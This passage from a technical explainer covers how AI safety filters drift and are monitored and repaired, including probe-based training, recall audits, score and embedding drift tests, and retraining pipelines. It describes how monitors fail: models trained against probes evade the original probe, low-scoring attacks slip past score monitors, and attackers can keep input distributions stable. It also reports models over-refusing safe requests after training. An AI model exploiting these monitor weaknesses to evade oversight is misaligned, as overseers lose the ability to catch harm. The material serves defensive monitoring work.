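Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $K$ measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on ordinary requests, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. The first part becomes zero once every token scores −1 or lower.

The researchers compared keeping the probe frozen, updating it from its current weights after each step, and training a new one from scratch after each step. The table shows the results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is the average score a language-model judge gave to answers to 40 harmful requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (detailed harmful help). The last two columns give the AUC of a fresh linear probe trained after the experiment.

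| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUC of fresh probe, Mistral | AUC of fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen, the training loss fell to zero but the models remained harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until the harmful ones fell below its threshold. The two kinds of answer could still be separated, so the failure resembles an update that makes a threshold wrong but leaves AUC almost unchanged.

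Updating the probe prevents this shortcut because the threshold moves with the activations. The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° during training, and harmfulness fell sharply. The fresh probes performed almost as well as those on the original models, so the retrained models still represented harm in a way that a linear probe could find. However, the researchers tested the fresh probes on existing texts, not on the harmful answers that the retrained models still gave, which might be harder to detect.

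Training against a probe has the same limitation as blocking, because the probe's score identifies bad answers but doesn't specify what a good one would be. In the selected models trained with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. When a user asked for a bomb tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled. In a separate honesty experiment, a model trained against deception probes stayed coherent, and training against a single linear probe raised its honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63.

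The safety gains were also easily lost. Fine-tuning one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama model, with its ordinary refusal training intact, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. An operator could therefore lose all of the safety gains in its next routine update.

### What happens to the original probe

A probe that loses accuracy during this training may still be the live service's filter. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same two models and tracked the original probe. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they refitted the probe used for training. A new threshold could not have repaired the original probe, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Newly fitted linear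 probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86.

The cause seems to be how training uses the score. The method above calculates how each activation affects the score and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The model can therefore lower the score by writing something different or by representing the same text differently. Fel and colleagues also tried using the score only as a reward, which makes low-scoring answers more likely but does not directly push the activations in any particular direction. In one version, a frozen copy of the original model read the answers and supplied the score, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the score.

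With this frozen copy, the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85 on the trained models. The average harmfulness score on a standard set of requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. When training acted directly on the activations, it fell only to between 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded alarming, compared with 2% to 10% for the direct method. After longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. Most of the harmfulness results come from a single training run per setting.

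The same researchers found a similar pattern in an unrelated task, with three runs per method. They trained a model to solve number puzzles while penalising it for opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. When training acted directly on the activations, the original probe's accuracy at detecting attempts to open the file fell from 98% to 57%. With the other methods, it stayed between 87% and 90%. Refitting the probe restored its accuracy to at least 97% in every case.

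Rotation alone did not explain these failures. On the Mistral model, the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one rotated by about 50° under the frozen-copy reward, yet the original probe kept its AUC of 0.84. This agrees with Tsatsos's finding that large rotations in real successors did little damage to old probes.

Ordinary retraining can also degrade a probe's performance, even when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for a property other than harm while a model learned from a coding reward. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting it at each stage still left the score at 0.792. If the same happens to safety probes, an operator updating both the main model and the probe should finish the main model first, since a probe fitted to the old activations may be out of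 date when the new model goes live.

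## How can an operator tell that a filter has drifted?

The surest way to detect drift is to label recent exchanges and count the filter's errors. This takes many labels because harmful exchanges are rare, so operators also monitor signals that don't require labels, such as the filter's scores. When one of these signals changes, operators often can't tell from it whether the filter has become less accurate.

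### How many labels an audit needs

Precision is easy to check, because the operator only has to read flagged exchanges. The invented service flags about 1,090 a day, and labelling roughly 700 of them would measure its 8% precision to within 2 percentage points. Recall takes far more work to measure, because it also depends on the harmful exchanges that the filter passed.

If the true recall is $r$ and the operator has $n$ harmful exchanges, the margin of error at 95% confidence is $1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 points,

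$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138.3,$$

so the operator needs 139 harmful exchanges. Only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, so a random sample would have to contain about 1.4 million exchanges. That is more than the service handles in a day, and someone would have to label every one.

Labelling the flagged exchanges separately hardly helps. The operator would know that the filter catches 90 harmful exchanges a day, but would still have to estimate the 10 it misses among nearly a million passed exchanges. Reaching the same margin would take about 1.2 million labels.

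Social media companies have a similar problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this should mean precision and recall. They built a simple filter from ten words associated with toxicity and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

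To estimate recall with fewer labels, they used stratified sampling. A second classifier scores everything the filter passed, and the operator sorts the passed items into bands by score. People then label a random sample from each band. If band $h$ contains $N_h$ items and a share $\hat{p}_h$ of its sample is harmful, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h\,\hat{p}_h.$$

A band in which almost everything is harmless needs few labels for its size, so labelers can spend more time on bands where the answer is less certain. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst choices of bands and sample sizes saved no labels.

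An operator can also base the bands on the classifier's own scores. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) recommends this because it works with any classifier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) gives an example from outside safety, a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Its true recall was 0.950, and estimates of that recall from random samples had a spread of 0.034. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread to 0.014.

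### How sampling by score can hide misses

Suppose that 8 of the invented service's 10 daily misses have scores just below the threshold, in a band of 10,000 exchanges. The other 2 are among the remaining 990,000 or so, which the filter scores as clearly harmless. Dividing the labels between the two bands in the best proportion reduces the number needed from about 1.2 million to about 355,000. More than 80% of those labels still go to the low-scoring band, where reviewers will find very few misses.

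Skipping that band would reduce the number of labels needed to about 10,000, and on an ordinary day the estimate would be only slightly wrong. But if a new jailbreak spreads, as in the earlier example, and the filter misses 27 of the 30 exchanges that use it, all with low scores, the estimate would leave out those 27 misses.

| | Ordinary day | After the new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 90 | 66 |
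| Missed, just below the threshold | 8 | 6 |
| Missed, with low scores | 2 | 28 |
| True recall | 90% | 66% |
| Estimated recall if the low band is skipped | 92% | 92% |

The audit would show the same recall before and after the attack. Stratified sampling is unbiased only if people label some items from every band, including those where the filter's confidence is highest. Using a separate classifier to form the bands can reduce the number of labels needed, because another model may give higher scores to harmful exchanges that the filter scores as harmless. If that second classifier is poor, the operator needs more labels, but the estimate stays unbiased.

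### Comparing distributions without labels

A label-free test compares recent traffic with a reference sample from a time when the filter worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic does this with the filter's scores. For each possible score $x$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share for recent scores. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

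$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)|.$$

The table gives an example with 100 scores in each sample.

| Score at or below | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week | 70% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| This week | 52% | 66% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| Gap | 18 points | 22 points | 11 points | 5 points | 1 point |

If no other score has a larger gap, $D$ is 0.22. With samples of this size, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.19 in only 5% of comparisons, so this result would normally count as a change.

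The test has a serious weakness when harm is rare, because $D$ cannot exceed the share of traffic that has changed. The new jailbreak changes 30 exchanges in a million, so it can move $D$ by at most 0.00003. Even if the operator compared two full days of a million scores each, $D$ would have to reach about 0.0019, more than 60 times that amount, to be distinguishable from chance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, the vectors a model computes to represent each text. It measures the average similarity between pairs of texts within the reference sample, within the new sample, and across the two. If texts in each sample resemble one another more than they resemble texts in the other sample, the traffic has probably changed. MMD can detect new subjects or languages even when the filter's scores look unchanged.

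Neither test can detect a pure change of policy, such as the invented service's ban on lock-picking instructions, because the requests and their scores stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as the fundamental limit of methods that use only the inputs, and adds that attackers can exploit it by keeping the overall distribution of inputs the same.

### How quickly a score monitor raises an alarm

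Leong tested KS monitoring on four safety classifiers: two small ones based on a language model called DeBERTa, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts of another kind. There were five kinds:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based mixed language of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long texts
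- public jailbreaks
- harmful prompts with endings that a program had optimised to fool a classifier

The monitor measured the gap between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the same number from the start of the stream. The alarm threshold was set by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and choosing a level that the largest gap in each stream rarely exceeded. Each test stream was paired with one that never changed. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the change and the unchanged stream set off no alarm.

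By this standard the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in 800 runs. The other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms, and no change went entirely unnoticed. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The average delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish. Leong later fixed two faults in the detection code and repeated all 800 runs, which raised the detection rate by only 0.2 points.

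These results are weak evidence that the alarm can detect lost accuracy in a real service, because each stream switched from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a filter that worked perfectly would set off the alarm, since its scores should rise when harmful prompts arrive.

A change in a classifier's scores can have little to do with its accuracy. In one test, a length limit in the software cut the harmful passage from two-thirds of the long texts before the classifiers scored them, yet the monitor still detected the change in 78% to 95% of runs, depending on the classifier. In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier gave most of these prompts low scores, much like those of harmless ones. The monitor on Llama Guard, which the attack hadn't targeted, raised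 an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same few prompts, so the rates are rough, but they illustrate why a score monitor is weakest when an attack works.

### Small changes and false alarms

Real attackers rarely take over a whole stream of traffic. Leong simulated streams in which only a fixed share of prompts changed, using artificial scores modelled on DeBERTa's. KS monitoring with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of the changes only when that share was 20% or more. Leong also built streams from real DeBERTa scores, in which the share rose gradually. There, the monitoring detected 67% to 87% of changes when the final share was 20%, and 33% to 57% when it was 15%, depending on how he set the alarm.

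Methods that accumulate evidence did better in the simulation. One of them, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

where $z_t$ is how far the latest score lies above its usual average, in standard deviations, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. A single high score soon fades from the total, but a steady excess builds up until it sets off the alarm. CUSUM detected changes in 4% of the traffic, after about 930 prompts. An exponentially weighted average, which gives recent scores more weight, performed almost identically.

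Even 4% is 400 times the share of harmful exchanges in the invented service. The simulation also started each detector exactly when the change began, which an operator could not do. CUSUM's false alarm rate on varied traffic is unclear, because it barely rose in one of Leong's tests, but in another CUSUM raised an alarm every time.

The size of the reference sample also matters. An early version of the paper reported that another cumulative test was better than KS at detecting small changes, but that test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When Leong gave both tests 500, KS was at least as sensitive, and he withdrew the claim. KS detected a change in 30% of prompts in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores, and in all 10 with 500.

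Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off a KS monitor. When Leong replaced the usual harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so operators should calibrate a monitor on their own traffic rather than on the usual harmless prompts.

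Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has about a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days, if the days are independent. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard table of personal and income data, with no drift. The population stability index, a common industry measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each had 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with alarms per 30-day period at every sample size.

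Singh also concludes that stricter cut-offs reduce false alarms but miss some drift. Theory predicts this, but his detailed results show the same numbers of false alarms with and without them, so they don't support his conclusion.

In his tests, MMD with default settings almost never detected a change in people's ages, one of 14 columns of data. It did much better on Leong's safety-classifier streams, where MMD on embeddings detected the change in all 120 runs as soon as it had a full window of new prompts. This is probably because every prompt in the window was new and usually harmful, whereas only one column changed in the table. A small change in one kind of request would probably be harder for MMD to detect.

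### Why adapting without labels failed

After an alarm, an operator would like to correct the filter before new labels arrive. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible labels. It uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the correct label, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the filter abstains and a person can decide.

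The 90% guarantee fails when traffic changes. A standard correction gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, using

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

To estimate these weights, he trained a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions and he had only a few hundred examples, so this classifier separated old from new perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers. It scored every old example as unlike the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum the software allowed. Because the weights were all equal, they had the same effect as no correction.

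The usual diagnostic, which estimates how many examples effectively contribute to the result, can make this failure look like success. A high number is normally good, but here it was 300 out of 300 because all the weights were equal. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's sets contained the correct label only 17.5% of the time, and the correction raised this to 19%. For DeBERTa, the only classifier whose weights still varied, the correction raised it from 39.5% to 78.5%.

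Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the weights vary again. On public jailbreaks, coverage (the share of sets that include the correct label) rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so this was not the kind of shift the method is designed for. Leong also didn't measure how often the filter abstained, which matters because a filter that always answered "harmful or harmless" would have 100% coverage but be useless.

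### When a monitor returns no score

Some operators use reasoning models to check a filter's work. In the earlier example, three such models returned no scores because they were limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 500 tokens, they scored at least 99% of the same prompts and separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones perfectly.

Intermediate token limits may be more dangerous, because the missing scores can be concentrated among attacks. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, needed 46 tokens to score half of the simple harmless prompts and 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with optimised endings. With a limit of 80 tokens, it would score almost all the harmless prompts but only about 13% of the attacks. The attacks also differed from the harmless prompts in length and wording, so their harmfulness may not be why they needed more tokens.

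Leong first noticed the problem because his software recorded every empty reply as a maximum-risk score, which made 12 models appear to flag everything. Software that treated empty replies as safe would pass every unscored attack. An operator can avoid both errors by recording empty replies as failures and tracking how often they occur.

### Monitoring harm as well as overall change

A monitor can also track signals closer to the harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined five monitors and tested them on two changes of data. In the first, a classifier trained on earlier comments from the news-site collection Civil Comments had to classify comments from 2017. In the second, a classifier trained on a different set of toxic comments had to classify DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

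| Monitor | What it tracks | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text | Frequencies of short character sequences | No alarm | No alarm |
| Identity harm | Attacks on identity groups, as marked by annotators | Alarm | No annotations |
| Uncertainty | How close predictions are to 50% | No alarm | Alarm |
| Toxic risk | Average predicted toxicity and the share predicted toxic | No alarm | Alarm |
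| False-negative risk | Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Alarm | Alarm |

The global text monitor missed both changes. On Civil Comments its value was 0.08, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. On DynaHate the value was 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught that change.

The Civil Comments result supports the argument that overall text can look stable while the harmful part changes. But the only two monitors that detected the change needed people to annotate the new comments. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live service could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they didn't test either. The false-negative monitor can also rise because toxic comments have become more common, even if recall stays the same.

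After an alarm, the researchers retrained the classifier on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly from likely errors and uncertain cases. On Civil Comments, recall on toxic comments rose from 0.8453 to 0.8777. The gain on DynaHate was larger, with recall rising from 0.7107 to 0.8523. They also reset the threshold on new data, aiming for a recall of 0.85, so retraining may not explain all of the improvement.

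The reported accuracy and miss rates imply that, alongside the improvement on DynaHate, the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. On Civil Comments, that share stayed at about 21%, so the improvement there is more convincing. Retraining on 800 randomly chosen examples gave lower recall, at 0.8501 and 0.8171. However, the reported figures imply that toxic comments made up about 50% of the Civil Comments test data for the selected examples and 33% for the random ones. The researchers apparently didn't test the two methods on the same mix of comments, so the advantage of careful selection is uncertain.

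### When two classifiers disagree

An operator can run a second classifier on the same traffic and look for exchanges where the two scores differ sharply. Leong tried this on 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe. Disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and disagreement with the other small classifier flagged 46. Random endings of the same length set off an alarm only 12% of the time, so the alarms were not merely a response to strange text.

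This method works best on attacks like these, which were designed to fool one particular classifier. New slang or an unfamiliar subject might fool both classifiers, especially if they learned from similar data. In another of Leong's tests, two models mostly agreed that 50 prompts were harmful, and disagreement flagged only one of them. That does no damage when the filter blocks the prompts anyway, but a harmful prompt that both models pass also goes unflagged.

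Disagreement among predictive models can also help to distinguish harmful drift from harmless change. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use it to raise an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen. They report few false alarms when the data changed without lowering accuracy. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and hospital data, so it still needs testing on safety filters. Sandoval and Topcu try to estimate whether a filter's verdicts are correct, which could guide repairs as well as monitoring.

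A second classifier is probably more useful for choosing which exchanges to label than for measuring accuracy by itself. In Leong's tests, GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At those rates, it would flag about 7,000 harmless exchanges a day in the invented service, along with perhaps 8 of the filter's 10 misses. A person reading these would find about one miss in every 800 exchanges, compared with one in 100,000 in a random sample of passed traffic. GPT-4o-mini flagged 84% of attacks in English but 63% in Spanish, so the operator would still need to sample the exchanges on which both models agree.

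### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A large change in traffic, or in how the filter scores it | Rare harm, attacks that get low scores, policy changes |
| Confidence | More exchanges that the filter finds hard to classify | Errors that the filter makes confidently |
| Embeddings | New subjects, languages or styles | Whether the filter classifies them correctly |
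| Disagreement | Errors that only one classifier makes | Errors that both make |
| User reports | Wrongful blocks, and bypasses that someone discloses | Harmful answers that users wanted |
| Labels | Accuracy under the current policy | Rare errors that the sample doesn't include |

A classifier's confidence is a weak signal of drift because it comes from the same scores as the errors. On Civil Comments, the uncertainty monitor barely changed while missed toxic comments became more common, and a classifier can remain confident even when simulated drift in its embeddings has made it no better than guessing. User reports can reveal failures that no monitor is designed to find, as when Amazon researchers discovered a way around Fable 5's filters. But the number of reports is a poor measure of accuracy because most complaints are likely to be about wrongful blocks.

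An operator who knows what has changed can label far fewer messages. After the ban on lock-picking instructions, the service receives 3,000 such requests a day, so a search for messages about locks would quickly find the 139 forbidden answers needed to measure a recall of 90% to within 5 points. If nobody has retrained the filter and it still passes all of them, the first 20 would show this. The search would miss requests that avoid the usual words, so the operator would still need a random sample to look for those.

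## How is a drifted filter repaired, and what can the repair break?

An operator that has labelled enough exchanges to confirm drift can use the same labels to repair the filter. The table lists the possible repairs by how much of the filter they change. Larger repairs can fix more kinds of drift, but they can also damage parts of the filter that still work.

| Repair | What changes | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
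|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The threshold, or the mapping from scores to probabilities | Prior shift, or an update that moves all scores together | Harmful text that scores like harmless text |
| Corrective layer | A small added model reverses some verdicts | New rules and new traffic, if the filter's activations still separate the classes | Distinctions that the activations don't contain |
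| New written policy | The instructions that some filters read with each exchange | Changes of policy | Disguises and slang that the filter doesn't understand |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the current filter's weights | New attacks, language, uses and rules | Damage from earlier updates, unless the new data happens to correct it |
| Retraining from the base | All of the weights, using old and new examples | The same, plus damage from earlier updates | Kinds of harm for which nobody can produce good examples |

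A probe has so few weights that the operator would normally fit a new one instead of fine-tuning the old one.

### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Recalibration works when the filter still ranks harmful text above harmless text. After a prior shift, the operator can correct the probabilities by multiplying the odds of harm at each score by the factor by which the overall odds changed. Suppose harmful exchanges become ten times as common in the invented service. A text with a score of 0.1 had odds of harm of 1 to 9. Its odds are now about 10 to 9, so its score should be about 0.53.

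The new jailbreak from the earlier examples is a different problem, because the filter catches only 10% of the exchanges that use it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the operator could catch 90% of these exchanges by lowering the threshold, but the filter would also flag about 30% of harmless exchanges, or 300,000 a day.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives an example of the same limit. At a false positive rate of 1%, a small filter that outputs only a label caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a larger filter that writes out its reasoning first caught 10.1%. Rescaling the larger filter's scores could not close the gap because the order of the scores would stay the same.

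### Correcting verdicts with the filter's own activations

A filter's activations can contain information that its score does not. Sandoval and Topcu propose Regime-Conditional Verification, which uses this information to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong, without changing the filter. It adds two probes that read the filter's activations, not the main model's. One probe handles exchanges that the filter labelled safe, and the other handles those it labelled unsafe. Both learn from exchanges labelled under the operator's policy. A calibration step turns each probe's output into a probability that the filter's verdict is correct, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is below 0.5.

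Suppose the operator has just banned lock-picking instructions. The filter still labels them safe, but it is a fine-tuned language model, so its activations probably still represent what the text is about. The probe for safe verdicts can learn that a safe verdict on this subject is now usually wrong. If the probe gives a safe verdict a 20% chance of being correct, the system blocks the answer.

The method needs separate probes for safe and unsafe verdicts because a mention of poison, for example, makes a safe verdict more doubtful and an unsafe verdict more believable, while a single linear probe has to give each feature the same weight for both. Sandoval and Topcu tested three ready-made filters on two datasets, with ten runs for each combination. In all 60 runs, separate probes agreed with the policy labels more often than a shared probe did.

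The two probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the filters had missed. With Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, they caught 70%. Probes that used only the filter's confidence score caught 22%, so recalibration could not have produced most of the improvement.

However, the share of harmless items blocked in that test rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. A rise of that size would add about 31,000 wrongful flags a day at the invented service, while the repair could catch at most 10 more harmful exchanges a day. Harmful items were far more common in the dataset than in the service's traffic, so the operator would have to calibrate the probes on its own exchanges.

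The policy labels came from an AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, so probes trained on them can learn the judge's mistakes as well as the policy. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the filters' verdicts with the datasets' human labels instead, the corrections improved agreement in four of the six combinations of filter and dataset and reduced it in two. The larger drop was from 98.7% to 95.7%, for WildGuard on a dataset that included much of WildGuard's training data.

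### From an alarm to an audit and a fine-tune

The probes also provide an alarm that needs no labels. For each type of verdict, a monitor counts how many exchanges have an estimated chance of being correct below 0.5, and how many have one below 0.95. Like CUSUM, it accumulates evidence that these counts have risen above their usual rates. An alarm starts the following procedure:

1. The operator labels 300 exchanges from the current mix of traffic and uses them to refit and recalibrate the probes.
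2. It tests the new probes on another 300 labelled exchanges, which it did not use for fitting.
3. It accepts the new probes if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the drift and the false positive rate is at most 5 points above.
4. If the probes fail, it labels 300 more exchanges and tries again, up to a total of 1,200. If they still fail, it fine-tunes the filter and fits new probes to the changed activations.

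Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm and the repairs on simulated drift, with Llama Guard 3 as the filter. They chose ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training and mixed them into recorded traffic one at a time. For the alarm test, each category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor detected all ten categories in all ten runs, at the point where the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

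A KS monitor on the filter's scores did nearly as well. It also detected every change, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in 90 streams without drift, while the new monitor raised 14. Each stream had 19,000 exchanges, which the invented service handles in less than half an hour. With the same settings, the new monitor would raise about eight false alarms a day on that service.

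The repair procedure passed the test in step 3 within the label budget in 79 of 100 drift episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. But the new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 episodes. In the other 35, the old probes' recall was at least as high, so they might well have passed the same test.

Chance also affected the results. One test set contained only 47 harmful exchanges, so a single exchange changed recall by about 2 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 episodes passed, but three that had passed before failed. The limits are also too loose for a large service. They allow the false positive rate to rise by 5 points, which would mean 50,000 more wrongful flags a day at the invented service.

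The researchers fine-tuned the filter for one episode, which involved disinformation. Training on 480 examples raised the filter's recall from 76% to 83% but also raised its false positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. New probes lowered the false positive rate to about 3% and recall to 79%. However, the original filter also passed on a larger test set, with or without refitted probes, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

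Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. After each successful repair, the system adds the new attack to the reference traffic it treats as normal. In two of five experiments with consecutive attacks, a later attack set off no alarm. By then, attacks made up 54% of the reference traffic in one experiment and 43% in the other.

### Rewriting a policy that the filter reads

Some filters read the written policy along with each exchange, so the operator can change what they block without further training, for example by adding a sentence that bans lock-picking instructions. A small filter can apply such policies fairly well. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a filter with 4 billion parameters that scored 88.2 on a test with policies supplied at run time, compared with 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

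A filter that is given a written policy may not follow it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking exchanges that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and checking whether the filter then labelled the exchanges safe. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety filter, did so in 36% of cases, compared with 82% for Qwen3-4B, a general model, when it could reason first. Both had an F1 of about 56% with the full policy, so DynaGuard probably relied more on the kinds of harm it had learned in training.

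If the invented service used a filter like that and later allowed lock-picking again, the filter might keep blocking many of the newly permitted answers. The experiment only tested removing rules, and filters may respond differently when rules are added. Whether a rule is added or removed, the operator should test the filter on examples the rule covers.

### Fine-tuning on each new attack

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that fine-tunes itself when it meets an unfamiliar prompt. The filter, a version of the small 2019 language model GPT-2, compares each prompt's activations with the averages for the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If the prompt is further from the nearer average than 99% of the training prompts were, the filter treats it as a possible new attack and fine-tunes itself with LoRA.

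The researchers tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak, including requests in Zulu and in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. The filter learned from one prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although the slowest case took 38. Its F1 on familiar prompts stayed at about 85%, within 0.4 points of where it started.

These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because the updates and the test of what the filter had learned contained only jailbreaks. A filter that had learned to flag anything in Zulu would still have had a perfect score on that test.

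The F1 of 85% is also only about five points higher than a filter would get by flagging every prompt, because 640 of the 954 familiar prompts were harmful and harmful prompts are the positive class. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the weights instead of using LoRA, F1 fell to 80.0%. They take this as evidence that LoRA helps preserve the filter's earlier training. It may also mean that full fine-tuning produced a filter that flagged almost everything.

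### Retraining from the base in a production system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, maintains a commercial filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Sangfor starts a round of retraining when staff confirm that the filter mishandles a new jailbreak or category of harm. The staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

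For a new jailbreak, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests covering ten categories of harm. It also rewrites harmless requests, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat an unusual style as harmful. For a new category of harm, it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. For example, it might pair a request for a betting strategy with one for help to stop gambling. The system then checks the labels against instructions written for that threat.

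The system selects training data by running the current filter on each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. The system keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. It adds a quarter as many easy examples as hard ones for the class that the filter handles worse, and half as many for the other class. If 1,200 harmful gambling examples and 400 harmless ones were hard, it would add 300 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,100.

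The easy examples keep the new filter from overcorrecting. In the gambling round, a filter trained only on hard examples caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. With the selected mixture, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. With all 4,000 examples, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 2.0%, so the main advantage of selection is a smaller training set.

The system then trains a new filter from the original base model, using the examples it has kept from every round. Because old threats remain in the training data, the new filter is less likely to stop detecting them. If a round goes badly, the company can discard the result without affecting later versions. These are good reasons to start from the base model, but the main experiments don't compare this approach with further training of the current filter.

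A new filter must pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it replaces the current one. It passes if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and it has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If this F1 is below 90, the system generates new data. For any other failure, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. After a second failure, staff take over.

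The table gives the F1 for the six threats that the paper reports in detail.

| Threat | Original filter | After the round for this threat | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
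| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Some of these repairs mainly reduced false alarms. The original filter already caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones, compared with 1.7% for its successor.

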